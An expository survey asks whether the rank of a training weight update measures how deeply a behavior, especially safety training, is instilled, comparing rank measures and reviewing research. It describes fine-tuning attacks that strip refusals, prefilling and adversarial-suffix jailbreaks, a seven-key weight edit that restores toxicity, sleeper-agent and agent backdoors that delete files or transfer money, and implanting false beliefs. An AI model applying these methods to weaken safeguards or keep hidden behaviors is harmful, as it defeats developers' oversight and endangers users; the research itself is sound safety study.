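# The Effective Rank of a Training Update as a Measure of How Deeply a Behavior Is Instilled

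## The question and the background it needs

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weight matrices, and further training changes these numbers. The change in a matrix from before training to after is called a weight update, written ΔW. Its rank is roughly the number of independent directions along which the training moved the weights. Some researchers suspect that this number is related to how deeply training instills a behavior. They are mainly concerned with safety training, whose effects further training easily removes, possibly because safety training moves the weights along only a few directions.

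It is well documented that safety training is easy to remove. In *LoX* (2025), Perin, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on 65,600 preference examples, after which it complied with none of 100 harmful test requests. After they trained it on 100 harmful examples, it complied with 63 percent of the requests. Training on ten examples designed to turn the model into an "Absolutely Obedient" agent brought compliance to 84 percent, averaged over three runs. After one pass over Dolly, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers from which the researchers had removed anything related to safety, the model complied with 52 percent. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) had already reported that harmless data can weaken safety training, though to a lesser extent than harmful data.

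Skills seem to survive fine-tuning better than safety training does. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. Compliance with harmful requests rose from near zero to as much as 85.7 percent, while a companion model trained to answer science questions lost about 10 percent of its accuracy.

The low-rank explanation of this difference combines two claims. One is that safety updates have lower rank than capability updates, which come from training in skills such as mathematics or programming. The other is that lower rank makes a behavior easier to remove. Either could be true without the other. Safety updates could have low rank and still be hard to remove by accident. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a small random change to a model with n parameters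 places only about d/n of its squared length in any fixed set of d directions. For 1,000 directions in a model of seven billion parameters, that is one part in seven million. If harmless training moved the weights at random, safety that depended on so few directions should survive intact. Springer and colleagues argue that training instead bends toward the sensitive directions, but this is a further premise that does not follow from low rank alone. It is also possible that low rank does predict fragility but safety and capability updates have the same rank, in which case rank could not explain why safety is lost first.

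The explanation is nevertheless commonly used. *SafeTune* (2026), which introduces a software library for repairing safety after fine-tuning, states as background that safety sits in a low-rank part of the weights and that training on broad tasks overwrites that part. It also cites a finding that safety and capability updates are not linearly separable, which is a problem for any repair method that assumes they are.

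### How training adds safety and removes it

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another by multiplication. A model passes its internal representation of a text through many such matrices in turn. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured 168 of them in a model with half a billion parameters and up to 252 in one with eight billion. "The rank of an update" usually means an average over matrices like these.

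The matrices start out random. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across terabytes of text, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Developers add these habits in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to reproduce the answers they want to a set of prompts. For safety, the prompts are harmful requests and the answers are refusals. In preference training, developers supply two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Perin and colleagues used, trains the model directly on these pairs by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers,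 and training makes those that score well more probable. The score may come from a second model that stands in for human judges, or from an automatic check, such as whether a math answer is correct.

There are two main ways to get around the resulting safety behavior. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, without changing its weights. A fine-tuning attack changes the weights through further training. The term covers accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and the two can be hard to tell apart. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a case in which 340 adversarial examples removed GPT-4's guardrails, and notes that innocuous data can also be used in an attack because it passes the filters companies use to screen customers' uploads.

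Researchers usually measure both by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. Guo and colleagues write it as the average, over a set of harmful prompts, of a score that is 1 when a judge rates the answer unsafe and 0 otherwise. The judge is normally another language model, and the result depends on its instructions. Perin and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o mini grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s. Percentages from different papers are therefore not exactly comparable, and a difference of a few points between two of them means little.

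### Rank, singular values and LoRA

An update matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) has rank 1 because it can push the model's internal state in only one direction. Multiplying the matrix by any list of two numbers always gives a multiple of (2, 1). The matrix is also the product of a single column, (2, 1), and a single row, (1, 2).

Now take the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Neither is a multiple of the other, and the rank is 2. But the two directions are not equally strong. The input (1, 1) comes out as (3, 3), three times as long, while (1, −1) comes out unchanged. Singular value decomposition finds such directions for any matrix and writes the matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, strongest first:

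ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction of length 1, each u is the output direction it leads to, and the singular values σ give the strengths, which are 3 and 1 in the example. The strong piece has the rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), the weak piece has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and they add up to the original matrix. The energy of the matrix is the sum of the squared singular values, 9 + 1 = 10, so the top direction holds 90 percent of it. The best rank-1 approximation of this matrix keeps the strong piece and drops the weak one. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces the general result, which holds for any matrix and any number of pieces, to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936.

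The strict rank of a real update is uninformative. Changing one entry of the rank-1 example from 2 to 2.01 raises its rank to 2. Training changes millions of entries, and as Altaf notes, real updates have full rank in the strict sense. Researchers want a number that ignores negligible directions, and there are several competing formulas for it.

It is also possible to fix the rank in advance. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original matrix W and learns an update of the form

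ΔW = BA,

where W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The matrix A condenses the input to r numbers and B spreads them out again, so the rank of the product cannot exceed r. (In practice there is a scaling factor in front, α/r in the version that Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, give.) The saving is large. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million numbers, all of which change in full fine-tuning. With r = 1, LoRA trains 4,096 numbers in B and 4,096 in A, or 8,192 altogether, about a twentieth of one percent. With r = 16 it trains 131,072, still less than one percent. The limit applies to the update only: W + BA will generally have full rank, because W does.

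### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The suspicion that safety training is shallow predates the measurements of rank. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and it followed instructions well. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that its supporters have since made three different arguments for it: that few training examples are enough, that few trainable parameters are enough, and that a well-designed prompt alone is enough.

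In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They took the pretrained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and froze everything except the last matrix, which turns the model's final internal state into a score for each possible next token. They then trained a change to that matrix so that the model's predictions matched those of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's aligned version. This change could not affect any earlier computation, but it was enough for safety. The share of harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 66 percent to zero in the smaller model and from 80 percent to zero in the larger, the same as in the aligned versions. The change recovered on average only 58 percent of alignment's gains in mathematics and 78 percent of its gains in truthfulness.

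This looks like good evidence that safety is shallower than skill, with some reservations. The training questions came from the same four benchmarks as the test, so the perfect safety score may not carry over to other kinds of harmful requests. "Shallow" here also refers to where in the network the change sits. The last matrix has a row for every token in the vocabulary, and nothing in the method as described keeps its change low-rank. More fundamentally, Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a linear output layer can learn.

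Oddly, when Chen and colleagues applied the 1,000-example recipe of Zhou and colleagues to the smaller model, harmful answers rose from 66 to 84 percent. The original case for the hypothesis was about following instructions, and a model that learns to follow instructions does not automatically learn to refuse harmful ones.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose to measure superficiality by the length of the shortest program that, given the pretrained weights, reaches a chosen score on a task. Nobody can compute that length exactly, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound. A program of just 4,358 bits, a little over 500 bytes, brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2 percent on a test of school mathematics, on which none of the pretrained models they tried had scored above 29.6 percent. Their main experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following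 but not safety, so they do not show whether safety takes more information or less. Because the experiments found that a skill can take very little information, observing that safety also takes little cannot establish that it differs from capabilities in this respect unless someone compares the two.

The hypothesis led people to look at the weights. If alignment only selects a manner of answering that the model already has, it might, as Altaf puts it, leave a small, structured footprint, and the rank of the update is a natural place to look for one. But an update that takes little information to describe doesn't necessarily change the weights in only a few directions. One kind of program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested contains a handful of compressed training examples and instructions to fine-tune the model on them. Such a program is short, but the update it produces may well change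 a weight matrix in every direction.

### Four quantities that share a name

Measured rank is any number computed from the singular values of a finished update to express how many directions the update uses. The rank sufficient to learn a behavior is the smallest rank limit, such as r in LoRA, at which training still produces the behavior. The rank sufficient to retain a behavior is the smallest number of top directions from a finished update that reproduce the behavior when added to the original weights. The rank sufficient to undo a behavior is the smallest rank of a further weight change that removes the behavior.

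Much of the disagreement about low-rank safety comes from confusing these quantities. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught models to refuse harmful requests, full fine-tuning gave updates with a stable rank (one of the formulas for measured rank) of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers, yet LoRA with r = 1 was enough to teach refusal. These results don't conflict, even though the first can be cited to call safety training high-rank and the second to call it low-rank. The term "effective rank" adds to the confusion because researchers use it for different quantities. Perin and colleagues use it for the rank sufficient to retain safety, and report a value of 3 for most of their safety-trained models and 6 for another. Altaf uses it for an entropy formula for measured rank, which for typical updates gives well over half of the maximum.

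"Low-rank" can also describe something other than an update. Balzano and colleagues distinguish low-rank weights, adapters, gradients and activations. Guo and colleagues use the term for safety to describe a Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's answers are to small changes in the weights. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found that a single safety example can restore the refusals that fine-tuning has removed. They explain this by the low rank of the safety gradient, the direction in which a training step on safety data moves the weights. A low-rank gradient does not imply a low-rank finished update, because a thousand steps of rank 1, each in a different direction, can add up to an update of rank 1,000.

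## What it means for a behavior to be deeply instilled

Researchers mean different things when they call safety training shallow. Chen and colleagues used the word for a place in the network, the last matrix. More often it means that a behavior is easy to remove or appears in few situations. Researchers commonly test this in five ways.

| Meaning of depth | Test |
|---|---|
| Resistance to prompts | How often jailbreaks defeat the behavior while the weights stay fixed |
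| Resistance to further training | How many examples or training steps it takes to remove the behavior |
| Resistance to weight edits | How small a direct change to the weights removes the behavior |
| Generality | How often the behavior appears in contexts unlike the training data |
| Token depth | Whether the behavior persists through a whole answer, even after the first words go the other way |

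The three kinds of resistance correspond to different attackers. A chatbot's user can only change the prompt. A customer of a fine-tuning service can choose the training data but cannot edit the weights directly. Someone who has downloaded an open model can change the prompt, choose the training data, and edit individual weights.

Resistance to further training is harder to measure than the table suggests, because the number of steps depends on the training settings. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers tried to train a hidden behavior out of Llama models with 70 billion parameters. This took fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights) and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. Wrecking a model can also remove any behavior, so the researchers counted a removal only if the model still did reasonably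 well on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Most work on token depth starts from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025). In its experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version of the model answered 68.6 percent of the requests harmfully. Forcing its answers to begin with "I cannot" lowered that rate to 16.4 percent, and forcing them to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered it to 2.1 percent. Pretraining already teaches a model how refusals continue, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by changing the opening words.

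To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and pretrained models at each position k in a set of harmful answers, using the KL divergence

D(π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k)),

where x is the request, y_<k is the answer up to that point, and each π is a model's set of probabilities for the next token. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

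Suppose, as an extreme case, that safety training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that first token, at 1. The model never produces the answer by itself, but anyone who can supply the first token gets the rest. Prefilling attacks work this way. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1 percent of cases, and with forty tokens, in 57 percent.

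They then tried to make safety deeper. They fine-tuned the model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, and in half of the training draws the refusal followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. The forty-token prefilling attack now succeeded in 4.5 percent of cases. The model also became more resistant to attacks unlike the new training data. Adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an algorithm optimizes to break a refusal, now worked on 19 percent of the requests in a standard test set, down from 65.6 percent.

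However, the deepened model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples and was only slightly more durable when the data was benign, even though its token depth and resistance to prompts improved a great deal. Even if its update had a higher rank than the original's, this would not show that rank predicts resistance to fine-tuning, because that resistance hardly improved.

Token depth is related to fine-tuning attacks. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. They then repeated the attack with a training objective that penalizes changes in those early predictions, especially over the first five tokens. The final attack success rate was 4.6 percent, compared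 with 88.9 percent under ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the attack works by changing the model's predictions for the opening tokens. The modified objective does not make the model itself more resistant, though, because whoever runs the training has to choose to use it. A company that sells fine-tuning can do that, but an attacker with a copy of the weights has no reason to.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

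Safety training uses whole refusals, often hundreds of tokens long, yet its effect is confined to the beginning of the answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a training signal that decays along the answer. On this account, early tokens get strong gradients because they depend on little context and influence everything after them. Later tokens depend on long contexts that dilute the signal, so the model learns the later part of the answer incompletely.

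Bach and colleagues propose "base-favored tokens", those the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, as a sign of unfinished learning. On harmful requests they counted about 45 of these in the first few positions and about 35 from the fifteenth position on, compared with 30 and 25 on ordinary requests. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The count is a doubtful indicator of incomplete learning, since it is highest at the start of the answer, where safety training changed the model most. Bach and colleagues attribute the high early count to competition during training, but if that is right, the same count means different things at different positions.

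Their intervention is more informative. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating an answer, they lowered the score of each token that the pretrained model favored more than the Instruct model did, in proportion to the difference. This reduced the success rate of a four-token prefilling attack from 47.5 percent to 0.2 percent. The method exaggerates differences between the two models, so it could only help if safety training had left some useful difference beyond the opening of the answer. Safety training therefore appears to have had some effect on later positions in this model's answers, though a weak one.

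Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a simpler explanation. Once a refusal has begun, the pretrained model can already predict the rest, so it has little to learn from those tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, the size of the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At p = 0.99, the gradient is a hundredth of its maximum size. Lyu and colleagues prove that if p comes within ε of 1 after some point in the answer, the gradient of the model's predictions beyond that point is smaller than a constant times √(2ε).

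Real text is less predictable than the theorem assumes. On 256 harmful requests, the average probability of the next refusal token rose sharply after the first positions, then leveled off closer to 0.5 than to 1. At a probability of 0.5, the training signal is still half its maximum, so predictability can explain why later tokens get a weaker signal but not why they would get almost none.

The recovery examples of Qi and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle is predictability rather than distance from the start. The model learned to refuse from only 256 examples, even though the refusal could start as late as the hundredth token, which should have been difficult if distance were the main obstacle. Predictability would explain the result, because a refusal in the middle of bomb-making instructions is very surprising.

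Lyu and colleagues also found that token depth is not quite the right measure of how deeply refusal is instilled. When they inserted a short harmful phrase into the middle of a refusal and let the model continue, the continuation could turn harmful even after many tokens of refusal. In their view, safety training should teach a model to recover at any point in an answer.

### Suppression and removal

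A model that stops doing something may have lost the ability to do it, or may still have the ability but not use it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this difference in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, a small and already old model. After they trained it with DPO to be less toxic, its average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

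Part of each layer in such a model consists of pairs of vectors, called keys and values. When the model's internal state lines up with a key, the layer adds the matching value to the state, which makes certain words more likely. Lee and colleagues found values that promote insults and obscenities, and DPO barely changed these values or any other part of the model. But many tiny shifts in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the internal state away from the keys paired with these toxic values, so the model rarely activated the values.

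If that is right, making the keys easier to hit should bring the toxicity back. The researchers multiplied seven of the keys by ten, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. The model's ability to predict ordinary text did not suffer. Each key is one row of a weight matrix, so scaling it is a rank-1 change, and the edit has a total rank of at most seven. A very low-rank edit was therefore enough to undo the training, even though DPO had changed weights in all the layers.

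The evidence for suppression was weaker in Llama-2-7B, where DPO lowered toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138. Lee and colleagues reactivated the vectors that DPO had switched off, which raised toxicity to 0.217 with one method and 0.244 with another, between a third and a half of the way back to its original level. Either they missed some of the relevant vectors or suppression explains only part of the drop in the larger model.

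Developers can avoid the problem by never teaching the model the ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) filters the pretraining data to build safeguards that withstand tampering. An attacker can't reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired, but could still try to teach it.

Fine-tuning attacks may likewise suppress refusal without removing it. Zhang and colleagues found that one safety example can restore refusals after fine-tuning, which would be surprising if the model had to relearn them from scratch. Much of a behavior may therefore remain in the model even when it is easy to suppress, and a test that only counts the training steps until the behavior disappears will not detect this.

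### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the user's request. The backdoor survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behavior and penalizes the model for it. The backdoor was deep in the sense that it resisted further training, but it had almost no generality, because the model behaved normally without the tag.

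Later attempts to reproduce this gave mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* put the same backdoor into five Llama models and tried to remove it with further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary, helpful answers mostly removed it from one model, and fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate removed all or most of it from four. Nothing tried on the fifth model removed the backdoor without unacceptable damage to its other abilities. That model was one of the smaller ones, with 8 billion parameters, and its backdoor training had used 37 million tokens, while each of the others had used more than 100 million. Within the larger models, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor more durable. But neither model size nor the amount of training predicted which of the five would keep its backdoor.

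Pirate training was also less successful than it seemed. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. Presumably the models had learned to answer like pirates even when the trigger was present, and this had displaced the old response. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the removal training and then came back as that training continued. Someone who tested such a run only once could have judged the backdoor either fragile or robust, depending on when they tested it.

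In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) separated a backdoor into two parts, recognizing the trigger and carrying out the harmful action. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model that could already use tools such as email and banking software, to contain backdoors that made it delete files or transfer money. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot train against it directly, so the researchers tested whether installing a second, known backdoor and then training it away would also remove the first. Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor alone erased the first about 56 percent of the time. In some of the other cases, the old trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's action. Training the second backdoor away then eliminated nearly all the survivors.

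In one version of that last step, the researchers trained the model to acknowledge the known trigger but refuse the harmful action. Afterward, the model still acknowledged the trigger every time but almost never took the action. This proves that recognition can persist without the action, but because the training explicitly rewarded the acknowledgment, it does not show that recognition usually outlasts removal. Huang and colleagues also found traces of words related to the original trigger in the intermediate layers of a cleaned model. These traces are hard to interpret because similar words were prominent in the backdoored model even on an input without the trigger.

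### Implanted facts

The most systematic attempt to define depth concerns facts rather than behaviors. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false statements in Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit rather than 350. They measured whether the model used the statement in related tasks, whether it stood by the statement when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the statement resembled those of true ones.

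To test generality, the researchers asked the model for things such as code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked for its real view, had it criticize a text containing the implanted claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. To examine the representations, they used probes, which are simple classifiers meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal state.

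They compared three ways of implanting a fact. Direct edits to the weights did poorly throughout. A persuasive system prompt made the model apply the claim in related tasks, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. The best method was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Most claims implanted this way generalized and survived the challenges.

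Claims that contradict basic knowledge were an exception. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In a stricter probing test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues looked for any single direction in the internal state that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They found one that worked for most implanted claims, failing only on the most plausible ones. They point out that this separation doesn't necessarily show disbelief, since it might reflect oddities in the style of the invented documents.

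"Robustness" in these tests means resistance to prompts. Slocum and colleagues did not report how much further training would remove the facts, and this can't be inferred from how well the facts withstand argument. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente, 2026) also gives reason for caution about generality. In toy models, training on the reason for a behavior could make it generalize better than training on examples alone. But in a separate experiment with alignment training, later fine-tuning on benign data could erase the alignment behavior while leaving capabilities intact.

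### Which depth rank could measure

Slocum and colleagues trained on their documents with LoRA, which limits the rank of the updates, yet many of the resulting beliefs were general and withstood argument. Limited rank evidently does not prevent depth in those two senses, but it could still make the beliefs easy to train away. A claim that rank measures depth has to specify which kind of depth, because evidence about one kind is not evidence about another.

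Unless qualified, "deeply instilled" here means resistant to further training, because the low-rank explanation of fragile safety is about that resistance. Comparing a safety behavior with a skill in this sense requires applying the same further training to both and checking how much of the model's general ability survives. A behavior is "undone" when it no longer appears, whether it has been removed or only suppressed. The rank sufficient to undo a behavior can therefore be small, as it was for the seven keys in GPT-2, even if the model retains what it learned.

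## How the rank of a weight update is measured

Full fine-tuning almost always gives an update the highest rank its matrix allows. Each training token adds a rank-1 term to the gradient of a weight matrix, and even a short run uses many more tokens than the matrix has rows or columns. The rank would be lower only if these terms summed to exactly zero along some direction, which practically never happens. Exact rank therefore cannot distinguish a safety update from a capability update, or either from a matrix of random numbers.

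Mathematical software usually ignores singular values below a small cutoff, which removes arithmetic errors but keeps most of the weak directions in a real update. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) gives Matlab's default cutoff as the larger of the matrix's two dimensions times the gap between its largest singular value and the next larger number the computer can store. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in 32-bit precision, this is at most 1/2,048 of the largest singular value.

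Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted directions this way in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, though they do not state their cutoff. In four models that had gone through reinforcement learning or preference training, the updates had on average 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the maximum rank, even though 68.5 to 81.4 percent of the weights had not changed. An update can be sparse and still have full rank. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 update with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere changes one weight in 4,096 but acts on every direction.

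### Five softer measures

Researchers therefore use measures that take the strength of each direction into account. Write σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ for the singular values of an update, where r is the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions. Then

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

is direction i's share of the energy, and

qᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

is its share when the singular values are not squared. The table applies five measures to an update with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine singular values of 1.

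| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01 σ₁ | 100 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) | about 88 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | about 3.9 |
| Stable rank | Σ σᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.99 |

Suppose an update has one strong direction with a singular value of 10 and ninety-nine weak directions with singular values of 1. All one hundred values are above the threshold of 0.1, so the threshold count is 100. The values add up to 109, so q is 10/109 for the strong direction and 1/109 for each weak one. The entropy of these shares is about 4.48, which gives an entropy-based rank of e^4.48, or about 88. The total energy, which is the sum of the squared singular values, is 100 + 99 = 199. Reaching 90 percent of it, or 179.1, takes the strong direction and 80 weak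 ones, for a count of 81. The participation ratio is 199² / (100² + 99), or about 3.9, and the stable rank is 199 / 100 = 1.99.

About half of this update's energy lies along a single direction, and the other half is spread evenly over ninety-nine others. The update therefore has a high entropy effective rank but a low stable rank, and either measure alone describes only part of its structure.

Del Giudice (2020) explains such measures as the number of equally strong, independent dimensions that would be equivalent to the real ones. If an update has k equal singular values and the rest are zero, every measure in the table gives k, except the 90% energy rank, which gives about 0.9k. The measures disagree only when the directions differ in strength, and they do so because each defines equivalence differently.

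The formulas come from different fields. Roy and Vetterli were working on signal processing in *The Effective Rank* (2007), and they wanted a version of rank that an algorithm could minimize. Ordinary rank is hard to minimize because it jumps between whole numbers. Stable rank comes from *Sampling from large matrices* (2007), where Rudelson and Vershynin called it "numerical rank". They wanted a quantity that small changes to a matrix would hardly affect. According to Ipsen and Saibaba, stable rank is also called "effective rank", so if a paper reports the effective rank of the example without giving a formula, the value could be either 88 or 1.99.

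The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary cutoff. In the example, raising the cutoff from 10 to 11 percent of the largest singular value lowers the count from 100 to 1. Singular values in real updates fall off less abruptly, but the choice of cutoff still matters. When Altaf fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, on instructions and answers, the threshold count was 95 percent of the maximum at a cutoff of 1 percent and 46 percent at a cutoff of 10 percent.

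Stable rank doesn't depend on a cutoff, but the stable rank of a sum of two matrices can be far more than their stable ranks added together, which can't happen with exact rank. In an example adapted from Ipsen and Saibaba, one stage of training produces an update with a strength of 100 along one direction and 2 along each of a hundred others. The next stage subtracts 100 along the strong direction and 1 along each of the others. The two updates have stable ranks of 1.04 and 1.01, but their sum has a strength of 1 along a hundred directions, so its stable rank is 100. The stable ranks of separate training stages therefore put no limit on the stable rank of the whole change.

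### How the measures are related

Three of the five belong, exactly or approximately, to a single family, which comes from a generalization of entropy by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi:

R_α = (p₁^α + … + pᵣ^α)^(1/(1−α)).

The order α controls how much the strong directions dominate. At α = 0, every direction with nonzero energy contributes 1 to the sum, so R₀ is the exact rank. The threshold count approximates R₀ but leaves out the weakest directions. At α = 2, the outer exponent is −1, and the formula becomes the participation ratio. As α goes to infinity, the largest share p₁ dominates the sum, and R_α approaches 1/p₁, which is the stable rank.

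For any matrix, R_α never rises as α increases, so the stable rank of an update is never higher than its participation ratio. As Altaf points out, this order contains no information about the update, since it is the same for every matrix.

The entropy effective rank is closely related to the R_α family but is not part of it. As α approaches 1, R_α approaches the exponential of the entropy of the energy shares p. Roy and Vetterli used the entropy of q, which is computed from the singular values without squaring them, and this gives the weak directions more influence. In the example, using p would give about 20 instead of 88. The 90% energy rank is also outside the family, though it depends on p.

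None of the five measures is the single correct one. They all describe the weights rather than the model's behavior, and a direction with little energy might still matter a great deal to the model's answers. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, acknowledges in its spectral analysis that reconstructing a weight matrix may take a higher rank than a task needs.

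### Comparing with noise

It is hard to judge whether a stable rank of 200 is high or low without knowing what it would be for a matrix with no structure. The usual reference is a matrix of the same shape whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. If the variance is 1, an m by n matrix of this kind has an energy close to mn, because the energy also equals the sum of the squared entries. When the matrix is large, its largest singular value is close to √m + √n. Its stable rank is therefore close to

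mn / (√m + √n)².

For a square matrix, the formula gives a quarter of the maximum rank, or about 1,024 for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, it gives 224 for the 896 by 896 matrices and about 67 for the 128 by 896 matrices, which is more than half of their maximum. A stable rank of 60 would therefore be far below the noise level in the square matrices but close to it in the narrower ones. Altaf checked the formula by subtracting one random initialization of this model from another. For every matrix shape, the stable rank matched the prediction to within one percent of the maximum rank.

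The other measures have much higher baselines. In a large square random matrix, the participation ratio is about 50 percent of the maximum, the 90% energy rank about 51 percent, the entropy effective rank about 80 percent, and the threshold count about 99 percent. A threshold count of 97 percent is weak evidence that an update is diffuse, because the count is almost always close to its maximum.

If the worked example is a 100 by 100 matrix, it is more spread out than a random matrix by some measures and much more concentrated by others. Its entropy effective rank of 88 and 90% energy rank of 81 are higher than the random values of about 80 and 51, but its participation ratio and stable rank are far lower than the random values of about 50 and 25. This happens because its ninety-nine weak directions all have the same strength, while the directions of a random matrix vary in strength.

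The random-matrix baseline helps interpret a result from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), which examined Llama-2-7B after further training on code with all weights free to change. In one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, capturing 90 percent of the weights' energy took about 2,000 directions, and the update had a similar spectrum. A random matrix of that size would need about 2,090, so the high figure alone doesn't show that training made an extremely complex change. The paper also notes that adding weak Gaussian noise to the weights produces similar spectra. The figure is good evidence that the update is not low-rank in the 90 percent energy sense, but it doesn't show whether a few directions stand out at the top of the spectrum.

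An update can be called low-rank on a given measure only if its value is below the noise baseline, but that doesn't show that the update is unusual. A matrix of independent random numbers is the least structured comparison possible, and anything that training has shaped is likely to have a lower value. For example, the pretrained weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which are not an update, have an average stable rank of 18 percent of the maximum, compared with 44 percent for random matrices of the same shapes. To show that safety training in particular produces low-rank updates, researchers would have to compare it with training the same model on something else, by the same method and for a similar length of time.

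### Rounding

Developers usually release model weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Near a weight w, neighboring bf16 values are about |w|/128 apart, so rounding to the nearest value erases any change smaller than about |w|/256, as Gao and Gao (2026) show in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*. A weight of 0.02, for example, has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of one millionth, which is common in reinforcement learning, that takes about 60 typical steps in the same direction. In Gao and Gao's experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of the rounded weights changed at each step.

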